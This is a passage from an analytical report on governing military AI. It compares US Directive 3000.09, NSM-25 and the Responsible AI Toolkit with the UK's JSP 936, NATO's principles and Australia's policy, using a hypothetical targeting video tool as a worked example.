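Both versions of the directive require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper, the United States government called the term flexible and said the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

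The standard allows a commander to exercise judgment by deciding how, when and where to use the weapon, and does not require a person to approve each shot. For the munition in the valley, that could mean choosing the hour, checking the road for civilian traffic and confirming that the enemy has launchers there. Whether this is enough depends heavily on how long the commander's information stays accurate, since a road that was empty at dawn may be full of farm lorries by nine.

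The 2023 text partly addresses this problem. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or to stop or get further input from the operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had only the time limit. Scharre reads the new wording as a bar on autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and space. But the commander still chooses the bounds, and could choose an area of fifty square kilometres.

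The weapon's interface must also be readily understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Since 2023, designers must also use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. This requirement, which is also qualified by the word "appropriate", is hard to meet with a neural network.

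### Testing and acceptable failure

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers to undergo hardware and software verification and validation, followed by realistic tests. Testers must consider enemies who adapt and behaviour that nobody anticipated. Since 2023 these rules have applied to every acquisition route, including fast routes that normally involve less central oversight.

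In 2012, the measures were meant to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because testing cannot ensure how a weapon will behave against an enemy with decoys the testers have not seen.

The directive's new glossary defines failure widely enough to include human error, jamming and decoys. It explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive therefore accepts some residual risk, but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. It makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

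The definition of an *unintended engagement* makes the calculation partly a legal one. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An engineer who counts only malfunctions would miss some of these engagements. A strike that the commander intended, but on the wrong kind of target, would not count as an unintended engagement, so the legal review has to deal with it separately.

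The directive requires testing to continue after a system is fielded. The 2012 text required regression tests, which check that a software change has not broken existing safety features. It also required new tests whenever a change created a new operating state, meaning a new condition the system could be in. The 2023 text is less specific about methods and adds monitoring for changes in the system's design or surroundings. Testers must also confirm that staff can rapidly reprogram AI-enabled weapons using new data. For example, if an enemy finds a tarpaulin pattern that hides its launchers, the force will want to retrain the model within days. It will then need to repeat enough of the earlier tests to know what else the retraining changed. The directive does not specify how to do both quickly.

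### The senior review

Autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions need approval from three senior officials before *formal development* and again before *fielding*. A major programme enters formal development at a decision point called Milestone B. Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
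| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the system, training and procedures allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that staff can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Failures | The design reduces their probability and consequences | Safeguards and a monitoring regime are in place |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

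The 2012 directive required the same three officials to sign off before development and again before fielding: the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The department split the acquisition post in 2018, and the 2023 directive divided its duties between the two new posts. The 2023 directive also added a pre-development check that the design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets.

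Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again selecting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment

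An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs the review, unless an official waives it. The directive does not ban such a weapon, and the three officials may approve it.

The department widened the exemptions in 2023. To be exempt under the 2012 text, a supervised defensive weapon had to be at the base or on the crewed platform it protected, so somebody nearby could shut it down by hand. It can now be elsewhere on a network. The department also added an exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles, and Scharre points out that it lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 text omits an explicit 2012 safeguard that barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from starting to choose its own targets when it lost its communications link. However, a drone designed to do that would have an autonomous mode under the new text, so it would normally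 go to senior review.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This rule resembles Buchan's test of material change, and frequent retraining makes both equally hard to apply.

The military departments must separately arrange a legal review of the intended acquisition or modification of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. The lawyers consider all applicable domestic and international law, in particular the law of armed conflict. Senior officials can approve a weapon only after its legal review is complete.

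In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 version of the directive stated that such a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version dropped those words, so a waiver can now remove the legal review from the conditions for senior approval. However, a separate part of the directive, which the waiver does not affect, requires the military departments to conduct a legal review. This implies that the legal review is still mandatory, though the 2012 wording made that much clearer. Waivers are also easier to request, because any one of the four officials with a role in the approvals can now ask for one, whereas the 2012 version named three officials jointly. Congress has since required the department to notify it of every waiver.

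### Too permissive or too slow

Criticism that the directive permits too much began within a week of its release. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, described it as a rejection of the campaign for a ban, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons under certain guidelines. When the department reissued the directive, Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about these weapons. The critics have considerable support in the text, which bans no type of autonomous weapon and does not define "appropriate".

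The Department of Defense replied in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* that the rules exist to reduce failures that could cause unintended engagements. It also pointed to the requirements for realistic testing and lawful use. Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said the update would help the United States remain a leader in safety as well as in new systems. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the department has no controls, but it does not answer people who object to machines selecting human targets at all, however well tested the weapons are. Congress may at least learn how permissive the review is in practice, because it has required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

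There is less evidence for the opposite criticism, that the directive slows fielding. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had hampered the adoption of AI, and ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. But that complaint concerns earlier AI policy in general. The memorandum does not name the directive as a cause of delay or give an example of a weapon that the senior review delayed.

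Under the 2012 version, Scharre writes, a military service could not easily find out whether its weapon needed review or where to send the request. Two rounds of signatures from three very senior officials are also unlikely to be quick. The 2023 revision answered part of this criticism by naming an office to receive requests, adding a flowchart, and setting up a working group to advise programmes before they reach the senior officials. The process also exempts common defensive weapons and allows a waiver in an emergency. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of starting again. That seems the better remedy if most delay comes from disputes over how to classify a weapon, but nobody can tell without figures on how long the reviews take.

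### Principles, tenets and 64 lines of effort

The directive covers weapons, and most military AI is something else. In February 2020, the Secretary of Defense adopted five AI Ethical Principles for all of the department's AI:

- *Responsible:* staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- *Equitable:* the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
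- *Traceable:* the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data and design.
- *Reliable:* each AI capability has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable:* engineers design systems so that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

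The word "unintended" matters in the second principle because targeting software has to treat some people and objects differently from others. Its designers want it to be biased towards flagging missile launchers and ignoring tractors. If it also flags lorries more often in villages with a certain style of roof, that bias is unintended and probably comes from its training footage.

"Reliable" is the most testable principle, but it fits general-purpose models worst because the department would have to define and test each of their uses separately.

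None of the five principles states a duty under the law of armed conflict or gives programme managers day-to-day guidance. The department spent the next two years working on that guidance. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces the steps. In May 2021, the Deputy Secretary of Defense set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, users' trust in AI, the product and acquisition life cycle, the validation of requirements, a wider community of partners, and the workforce.

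The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in 2022. It divided the six tenets into 64 *lines of effort*, tasks that the department assigned to particular offices. Many concerned the tools, procedures and resources needed to apply the principles at each stage of an AI system's life. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides central guidance, while the military services and defence agencies do much of the work and find the staff for it. One of the first tasks they completed was appointing people to lead on responsible AI.

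The department expected this work to speed up adoption. The Pathway's reasoning, as GAO reports it, was that commanders hesitate to use software they do not trust, so better evidence about a system should lead them to adopt it sooner. This is plausible when the system works well, but evidence that a system works badly should slow or stop its adoption. A department that measured success only by speed would count that result as a failure.

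Since its 2023 reissue, Directive 3000.09 has required AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles and the Pathway, and the senior officials check this at both reviews. The principles also apply to other AI, including the video tool on its separate screen, but without those reviews.

### A video tool in the Responsible AI Toolkit

The CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023 to help teams apply the principles. It is a voluntary collection of questions, guidance and software that covers seven stages of a project, from intake and early ideas to testing, deployment and use. Its central procedure, the SHIELD assessment, is named after the initials of its six activities, some of which teams repeat as the project develops.

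An intelligence cell that wants the video tool would start at intake by describing the problem, the expected users and the person responsible for the project. It might find at this point that it needs more analysts rather than new software. If the project continues, the team *sets foundations* by listing the principles, laws and policies that apply and writing down *statements of concern*, such as "the tool may mistake farm lorries for military ones".

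Next the team *hones operationalisations*, which means turning each concern into something measurable. It could measure the share of civilian lorries that the tool marks as military, separately by day, at dusk and at night, and set a maximum for each. To *improve and innovate*, the team might then collect more footage of farm vehicles, or change the screen so that an analyst has to look at a second camera angle before confirming a box.

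During testing, the team *evaluates status* by comparing the results with its chosen limits. If the tool meets the limit by day but misses it at dusk, the team can keep working, restrict the tool to daylight, or take the unresolved concern to whoever decides on deployment. The team *logs for traceability* throughout, keeping the test data, the model version and the reasons for each decision. Someone investigating a bad strike would want these records, provided the team also kept logs from operational use.

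Once the tool is in service, the team *detects via continuous monitoring*. If snow doubles the error rate on lorries, the monitoring should show it. The team then limits the tool's use while repeating the earlier steps with new footage.

The Toolkit draws on NIST's framework, and its activities roughly match the framework's functions. Setting foundations is close to Map, honing and evaluating fall mostly under Measure, and improving and monitoring fall mostly under Manage. The logs and named responsibilities support Govern. The Toolkit's risk guide covers social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability concerns, a much wider range than the injuries and equipment damage covered by *MIL-STD-882E*.

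It has the same gap as NIST's framework, because the team largely sets its own limits. The format can also make a legal prohibition look like one more concern to reduce.

### National Security Memorandum 25

In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which covered intelligence agencies and other departments as well as the armed forces. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) aimed to keep the United States ahead in safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to develop international governance. Much of it concerned faster adoption. For example, it directed officials to simplify procurement so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete.

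A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the binding limits. It covered AI used as part of a *national security system*, broadly a government information system for military, intelligence or similar work. It committed military users of AI to the Political Declaration that the United States had promoted abroad. For AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, it deferred to Directive 3000.09.

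The framework had nine prohibitions. Agencies could not use AI to track or target people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They also had to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop the use of nuclear weapons.

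One prohibition bore directly on the law of armed conflict. Agencies could not use AI to estimate collateral damage or casualties before a strike, or to identify whether civilians were present, unless they had tested it rigorously and had its estimates overseen by trained staff. In practice, the framework permitted these uses with conditions, although it listed them as prohibited. An estimate that met the conditions could inform an officer's judgment on proportionality but not replace it.

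The tier below the prohibitions covered *high-impact uses*, in which the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, privacy, safety and similar interests. The framework presumed that certain activities were high-impact, including real-time biometric tracking for military action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist where this could affect their safety or liberty. The list was not exhaustive. It did not include marking lorries, but a cell that used the video tool's boxes as its main reason to strike would have struggled to argue that this use was not high-impact.

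Agencies had 180 days to begin following a set of minimum practices for these uses. Before using the tool, the cell would have had to:

1. assess its purpose, expected benefits, possible failures and data, and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives
2. test it in a realistic context
3. get an evaluation, where practicable, from reviewers outside the development team
4. look for harmful bias and take steps against excessive reliance on the output
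5. train the operators and make specific people accountable for decisions

While an AI system was in use, the agency had to keep monitoring it, have people review it periodically, and give staff a protected way to report unsafe behaviour. The agency was not supposed to use the AI if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks, or if realistic tests did not confirm that the system would work and that safeguards would be sufficient. NIST's framework has no comparable rule for stopping a project based on the balance of benefits and risks. The White House still let agencies decide how much weight to give each benefit and risk. A second set of safeguards protected federal staff and service members when AI affected decisions such as hiring and promotion.

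Each agency also had to compile an annual inventory of its high-impact uses and report it to the president's national security adviser. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for a particular system after a written assessment. The grounds included an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which a busy operations staff might find fairly easy to claim. But waivers lasted no more than a year unless renewed, whereas the waiver in Directive 3000.09 has no stated time limit. The officer also had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days, and the Department of Defense had to publish an annual count.

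President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in June 2026, about fourteen months after the minimum practices were due to take effect. The White House ordered a replacement policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days. The rescission mattered most for decision-support systems like the video tool, because the weapons directive does not cover them and the Toolkit is voluntary.

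### The cybersecurity approval process

A system that has been through all of this still needs approval to connect to a military network. The department grants that approval under its own Risk Management Framework, set out in Instruction 8510.01, which protects information systems from intrusion, tampering and loss of service. Despite the similar name, it has little to do with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

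The process has seven steps. Staff prepare, then categorise the system by how much harm would follow if its information leaked, was changed without permission or became unavailable. They select security controls to match, such as access restrictions and encryption, and put them in place. Assessors check whether the controls work. An authorising official then decides, based on the remaining risk, whether to grant an *authorisation to operate*, after which staff monitor the system. By granting it, the official accepts the remaining risk, as a safety official does under *MIL-STD-882E*, but here the risk is mainly to the system, its information and the missions that rely on it.

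A Department of Defense guide adapts the process to AI, from acquisition through use and monitoring to disposal. AI needs separate attention because an attacker can corrupt a model without breaking into the server that runs it, for instance by planting altered images in its training data. Ordinary security controls may not detect the tampering.

In September 2025, the department announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Its five phases cover design, building, testing, connection to the network and operations. The department considered the older process too dependent on checklists and occasional assessments, and wanted more automation and constant monitoring. The previous administration had already told agencies, in NSM-25, to speed up the accreditation of national security systems that use AI.

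If the video tool runs on a well-protected server with encrypted links and carefully controlled accounts, the authorising official could approve it even if it confuses farm lorries with missile launchers, because the official is not deciding whether an officer may rely on its boxes. Another version might recognise vehicles very accurately but depend on an outdated software library that lets an intruder alter the boxes. It could do well in the Toolkit's accuracy tests and fail the cybersecurity assessment. If a programme office reports only that its AI has "passed the RMF", readers cannot tell which kind of assessment it means.

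## How the United Kingdom, NATO and Australia adapted the frameworks, 2021–2026

The United States wrote separate rules for weapons, national security systems and network security, along with a voluntary toolkit. The United Kingdom put nearly all of its military AI under a single directive. NATO, the North American and European military alliance, agreed on principles for its members. Australia tested a method on a real product years before it published its current policy.

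### The British principles and directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) set out five ethical principles:

- *Human-centricity:* teams assess how a system affects people, for good and ill, throughout its life.
- *Responsibility:* identifiable people answer for the outcomes, and have defined means of control.
- *Understanding:* the people who work with a system understand it and its output well enough for their role.
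- *Bias and harm mitigation:* those in charge act to reduce unintended biases and harms.
- *Reliability:* teams can demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

Detailed rules followed in November 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. Its cover note acknowledges that many supporting tools did not yet exist and describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state". A team that cannot comply has to understand the resulting risk and plan how it will become compliant. The ministry committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years.

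The scope is wide, covering software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, decision-support systems, autonomous systems and language models used in personnel work. It therefore includes the video tool even if the tool runs on a separate screen in an operations room, which would put it outside the American weapons directive. Search engines and predictive text are out of scope, as are ordinary office assistants when the material they produce carries little risk. If an officer used an office assistant to summarise intercepts before a strike, the assistant would presumably come into scope, but nobody might notice because the ministry had not bought it for that purpose.

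JSP 936 has no list of forbidden systems. The ministry reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that designers could make it acceptable. By contrast, the American framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 listed prohibited uses.

### Who may accept the risk

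Each main part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees its AI governance. Its executive board sends an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants. Large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent check.

A project team assesses ethical risk at the outset and again whenever a material change alters the risk. It considers impact and likelihood together and arrives at one of five ratings, which determine where the project goes for approval:

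| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

The ministry gives special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects" (physical force) and to novel or contentious uses. Such projects must go to its AI policy unit when the risk is serious enough to concern the department's top leadership.

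The level of approval should depend on the residual risk, which the directive defines as the risk left if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. This definition can understate the actual risk. For example, a team might rate the video tool as moderate risk because an analyst checks every box. If analysts have thirty seconds per box and have stopped looking closely, the risk is higher than the rating suggests, and the project has gone to a more junior official than it should have. The rating depends on evidence that the safeguards work, and the team that wants approval produces most of that evidence. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for project teams made with the ministry's science laboratory, says the toolkit for these assessments is not available to the general public, so outsiders cannot easily check how teams choose a rating.

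Like NIST's framework, the directive has a halt rule for severe harms, but it improves on its civilian models by distinguishing harmful effects from a capability's intended military effects. A missile that hits its target therefore does not trigger the rule. Teams must still show that the benefit of using AI outweighs its wider negative effects.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) listed 17 organisations with a senior officer in post, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. These officers do not test or certify systems. Local project leaders manage most risks and escalate the larger ones. The ministry described its implementation as at "a formative stage" and named a shortage of qualified people as the biggest obstacle. It published no count of the systems its staff had rated, refused or halted.

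### From planning to retraining

JSP 936 does not prescribe a development process, but it sets duties for each stage. In the case of the video tool, they would work roughly like this:

| Stage | Main duties | The video tool |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Seek legal advice; plan how to meet the ethical principles; justify using AI at all where the risk is major or higher | The team records why existing methods of searching footage are not good enough |
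| Requirements | Analyse hazards; define the operating context and its data | The team specifies terrain, weather, camera height and vehicle types |
| Data | Keep training, test and verification data separate; record where data came from | Separate staff check the model on footage its developers never used |
| Model development | Supply the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses | A note warns that the model confuses two kinds of trailer |
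| Verification and validation | Test across the operating context, at its edges and beyond it | Testers see what the tool does when the camera drifts over a harbour |
| Use | Monitor the surroundings and performance | Staff compare a sample of boxes with what later footage showed |
| Modification | Test old and new behaviour after each update | After retraining on camouflaged launchers, testers repeat the farm-lorry tests |

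Engineers call the operating context the *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions for which they designed the system. Teams must demonstrate that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside those conditions. This is probably the hardest duty in the directive, which acknowledges that nobody can identify all such inputs in advance.

Safety engineers normally trace each requirement to a piece of code and a test, but no line of code in a neural network corresponds to "do not mark ambulances". JSP 936 instead requires teams to show that the training algorithm and the data together meet the intent of the requirement. The ministry accepts that people may be unable to explain an individual output, and relies on test results to judge the overall risk. A weapon could therefore satisfy the directive through its test results and still be unlawful under the ICRC's stricter view of weapons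 that their users cannot explain.

The directive suggests that a tool replacing human work should perform at least as well overall as what it replaces. The video tool's error rate can then be compared with the analysts' rate, provided somebody has measured theirs. But an overall figure can hide poor results for one class of vehicle, and a tool that matches analysts on lorries but does worse on ambulances would be a poor replacement.

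AI that the UK Ministry of Defence buys must meet the same level of confidence as AI it builds. Suppliers must document the origin of their training and test data, and must argue convincingly that any third-party software they used has not undermined the result. The ministry's contracts should cover access to data and algorithms as well as the finished model. In its 2025 report, the ministry acknowledged a pressing need for more consistent contract terms.

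### The link to the weapons review

The published directive has only a limited connection with the weapons review. It requires teams to analyse which functions are assigned to people and which to the AI in every mode of operation, partly to supply evidence for legal reviews. That evidence is valuable because a reviewer judging the video tool in its normal or expected use needs to know who decides what, and how fast. However, the directive does not mention Article 36 or specify when a review takes place.

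*The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) explains that in a traditional procurement, the ministry conducts reviews at several points, starting at "initial gate", when it commits money to developing a capability. These reviews cover only weapons, means and methods of warfare. Sari and Evans limit "means" to weapons and the equipment a weapon needs to work as intended, which excludes a decision-support system that only informs a commander. Such a system might count as a method of warfare if other forces struck the targets it nominated with no further human decision. Buchan's wider definition would include the video tool. Under the narrower definition, a tool that influences every strike in a campaign may never get a mandatory legal review.

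### What British suppliers need to know about the law

Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in the part of JSP 936 that deals with both. They argue that ethics and law are distinct and that attention to ethics cannot replace legal analysis.

They illustrate this with a teaching card that the ministry's science laboratory helped to produce. On the card, a commander orders an urgent strike on the recommendation of an AI system whose analysis of civilian movements was flawed, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. The card's commentary describes this as a "tragic outcome" and leaves open whether the commander or the developers are responsible. Sari and Evans instead apply the law. If the commander expected no civilian harm, the issue is whether they did everything feasible to verify the target. If they expected some, the issue is whether they made reasonable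 use of the available information in judging the harm proportionate. The commander met these duties if they had good grounds for trusting the system, considered the other available information and made an honest and reasonable mistake. If they had no good grounds for trusting it, they failed in these duties, whatever the developers did.

Ethical rules can also make a force more cautious than the law requires. JSP 936 directs teams to identify everyone a system affects, including the targets of military action, and to make the effects on them as positive as possible. Sari and Evans ask whether killing an enemy combatant, which the law permits, therefore needs extra justification when AI is involved. The directive distinguishes harm from intended military effect, which helps answer the question but does not settle it.

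The larger problem is with industry, where much military AI now starts as a private venture. The American company Anduril advertises that it does not wait for customers to tell it what they need. Article 36 does not bind a company working on its own account, and it does not stop even states from developing systems that would be unlawful to use. JSP 936 tells developers to get their own legal advice, but most British AI companies are small and have no lawyers who know the law of armed conflict. Even companies with such lawyers cannot decide how the United Kingdom interprets its obligations.

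Sari and Evans predict that the ministry will therefore discover legal problems late, after heavy spending. It would then have to pay for a redesign, restrict the system until it was of little use, abandon it, or field it at the risk of breaking the law. The more urgently the forces needed the system, the stronger the pressure to bend the rules would be. Sari and Evans want the ministry to avoid this by deciding what the law requires for particular uses, turning the answers into performance requirements and telling suppliers early. The legal team that conducts weapons reviews could advise companies, but it is already stretched and has no mandate to deal with industry at large.

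The argument is persuasive about incentives, though the article gives no example of a British system that the ministry had to redesign for this reason. The remedy would also be difficult. Sari and Evans point out that nobody agrees whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98, and that the answer depends on the circumstances of the attack. The ministry is therefore unlikely to produce a figure that holds for every strike. It could still require suppliers to make targeting aids show the age, source and uncertainty of their data, since a commander cannot check a recommendation without this information.

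In 2026, the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a practitioner's handbook, which Sari and Evans describe as the second part of JSP 936. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, explains that its two main forms are the *model card*, which records a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and the *system card*, which does the same for the whole system and its surroundings. The handbook's legal section was still unfinished when both accounts appeared.

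### NATO's principles

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, eight months before the British policy. The strategy has six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The first principle, lawfulness, explicitly mentions the law of armed conflict and human rights law. Neither the American nor the British list includes lawfulness as a principle, although both governments treat legal compliance as a separate obligation.

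NATO gave a committee of its members the job of putting the principles into practice. Its *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) describes the board as the focal point for this work. NATO also planned to use the board to apply the principles to autonomous systems. JSP 936 reported in November 2024 that the board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

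NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 but kept the principles. The published summary distinguishes narrow AI from general-purpose models, and mentions AI's energy consumption and a possible shortage of public training data. BABL AI's *NATO Updates AI Strategy to Address Emerging Challenges and Leverage Opportunities* lists standards, assessment templates and review processes among the planned outcomes. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the alliance released only a summary with few details. NATO has promised checks, but these documents contain none that the video tool could fail.

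A common certificate would be useful because allies share software. Under JSP 936, British officers must make sure that foreign AI meets British policy before their forces use it. Without a shared standard, every ally that receives the video tool has to repeat much of that checking or rely on the assurances of the supplier's country.

### Athena AI and the Australian method

Australia's approach grew out of a project that began in 2018. Athena AI, made by a small Brisbane company of the same name, uses a classifier to look for people and objects that soldiers may not attack. It alerts the operator when it finds signs of surrender or injury, non-combatants, or protected symbols such as a red cross.

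*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team developed a 70-page legal and ethical framework. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions based on limited intelligence, and outside experts reviewed them. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then worked out with the engineers how software could support the law and the rules of engagement. The team reviews the framework every six months in light of the neural network's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons-review experts.

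The team also kept an *ethical risk matrix* that records what the team will do about each risk, who will do it and by when. At every project milestone, the team checks whether it has reduced each risk, designed it out or still needs to watch it. Each neural network can be traced to its training data, settings and test results.

Some of these practices went into a 2021 report from the Australian Department of Defence, also called *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which drew on a workshop with over 100 participants from 45 organisations. It groups the issues under five headings, each with a question:

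- *Responsibility:* who is responsible for the AI?
- *Governance:* how do people control it?
- *Trust:* how can people trust it?
- *Law:* how can they use it lawfully?
- *Traceability:* how do they record its actions?

Law is one of five headings in this framework, but the Athena team treated passing an Article 36 review as a design goal from early on. Roberson and colleagues note that these reviews typically come late in acquisition, when changes are expensive. Athena's process is close to what Sari and Evans want from the British Ministry of Defence, and it shows that a small company can work this way if it has government money and outside lawyers.

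The article is weaker evidence that Athena AI works, because Bornstein belongs to the company, most of the other writers belong to the government-funded centre that supported it, and the article gives no accuracy figures. The design is also risky because Athena AI flags people whom soldiers may not attack, and an operator in a hurry could read the absence of an alert as permission. The law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, and a classifier's failure to spot a raised hand does not remove the doubt.

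### Australia's 2026 policy

Australia's 2024 policy on AI for the whole government exempted defence, Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. In March 2026, the Australian Department of Defence published *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers the armed forces and the department. It applies to AI, including frontier models, from research to decommissioning. Its three requirements are lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and controls proportionate to the risk.

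Staff must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study, develop or buy AI for a weapon system, so that lawyers can decide whether and when it needs an Article 36 review. This should help with the lateness that Roberson and colleagues describe. But the instruction covers only weapon systems, so a team building a decision-support system could miss it. The general duty to consider the law would still apply to that team.

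At each stage of a system's life, one *Accountable Officer* answers for it. The officer documents and accepts its risks, limitations and controls, and must explain them to the next officer before handing it over. The video tool would therefore always have a named owner. But unlike the British table, the policy does not specify how much risk an officer may accept before having to ask someone more senior.

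An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a scenario in which an ally's AI recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94 and the commander has ninety seconds to decide. The writer finds no published Australian doctrine on what standard the commander must meet, and proposes that such tools get a new Article 36 review when the model is updated, retrained or replaced.

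### Four wordings of human control

The British standard is "meaningful human control" exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove attributes the standard "appropriate human oversight" to JSP 936, but that phrase does not appear there; the closest wording is a passing mention of "appropriate oversight" in the foreword. NATO's principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with "clear human responsibility", and Australian personnel must exercise "informed judgement and care". The American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies specifically to the use of force.

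These differences affect a designer's work. For a munition that searches a valley for missile launchers, *oversight* suggests that somebody watches it and can step in, which they can no longer do if the enemy jams the data link. The designer therefore needs a reliable link, a clear display and a stop control that leaves enough time to act.

*Context-appropriate involvement* can include people who are far from the munition when it strikes, such as those who tested it or limited its search area and flying time. The designer might therefore do without a live link. Still, JSP 936 requires the team to set out where people exercise control in each agreed context, and to re-examine this if the force moves the munition from an empty valley to a town. "Meaningful" implies that the arrangement must also achieve a result, but Sari and Evans find little public guidance on which kinds of involvement the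 government considers enough for which uses.

NATO's *judgment and care* describes how people should behave while developing and using AI. On its own, it does not require any particular link, display or stop control. A designer could meet it with careful tests, good records and a named person in charge, though the separate principle of governability also applies. The Australian wording is similar, but the word "informed" gives the designer a reason to show the user the system's limits. The Accountable Officer then chooses a *control model*, and the policy's examples range from direct human supervision to machines teaming with other machines.

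In a coalition, a framework's wording may matter less than who built the tool. According to The Cove, Australian commanders deployed with allies work in practice to whatever standard the ally built into its software, but remain answerable under Australian law.

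## Matching each legal duty to a step in risk management

A commander who relies on software, whether an ally's or home-built, needs facts which other people must have collected, sometimes years earlier: what the software confuses with what, how long a check takes, and what went wrong last time. Each legal duty therefore has a place in the risk management cycle where somebody has to prepare for it. In terms of NIST's four functions, the match is roughly this:

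| Duty | Life-cycle stage | Risk function | Evidence needed | Who decides | What remains for a human at the moment of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | Study to adoption, and again after a relevant change | Map and Measure, then a decision under Manage | Expected use, failure rates in that use, gaps in the testing | The state, through its legal reviewers | Staying within the conditions of the approval |
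| Distinction | Requirements, data, testing, each attack | Measure | Error rates by vehicle type, place and light; how common military vehicles are | The officer who plans or orders the attack | Determining that this target is a military objective now |
| Proportionality | Testing, mission planning, each attack | Measure | Accuracy of estimates of civilian presence and damage | The same officer | Weighing expected civilian harm against the advantage of this attack |
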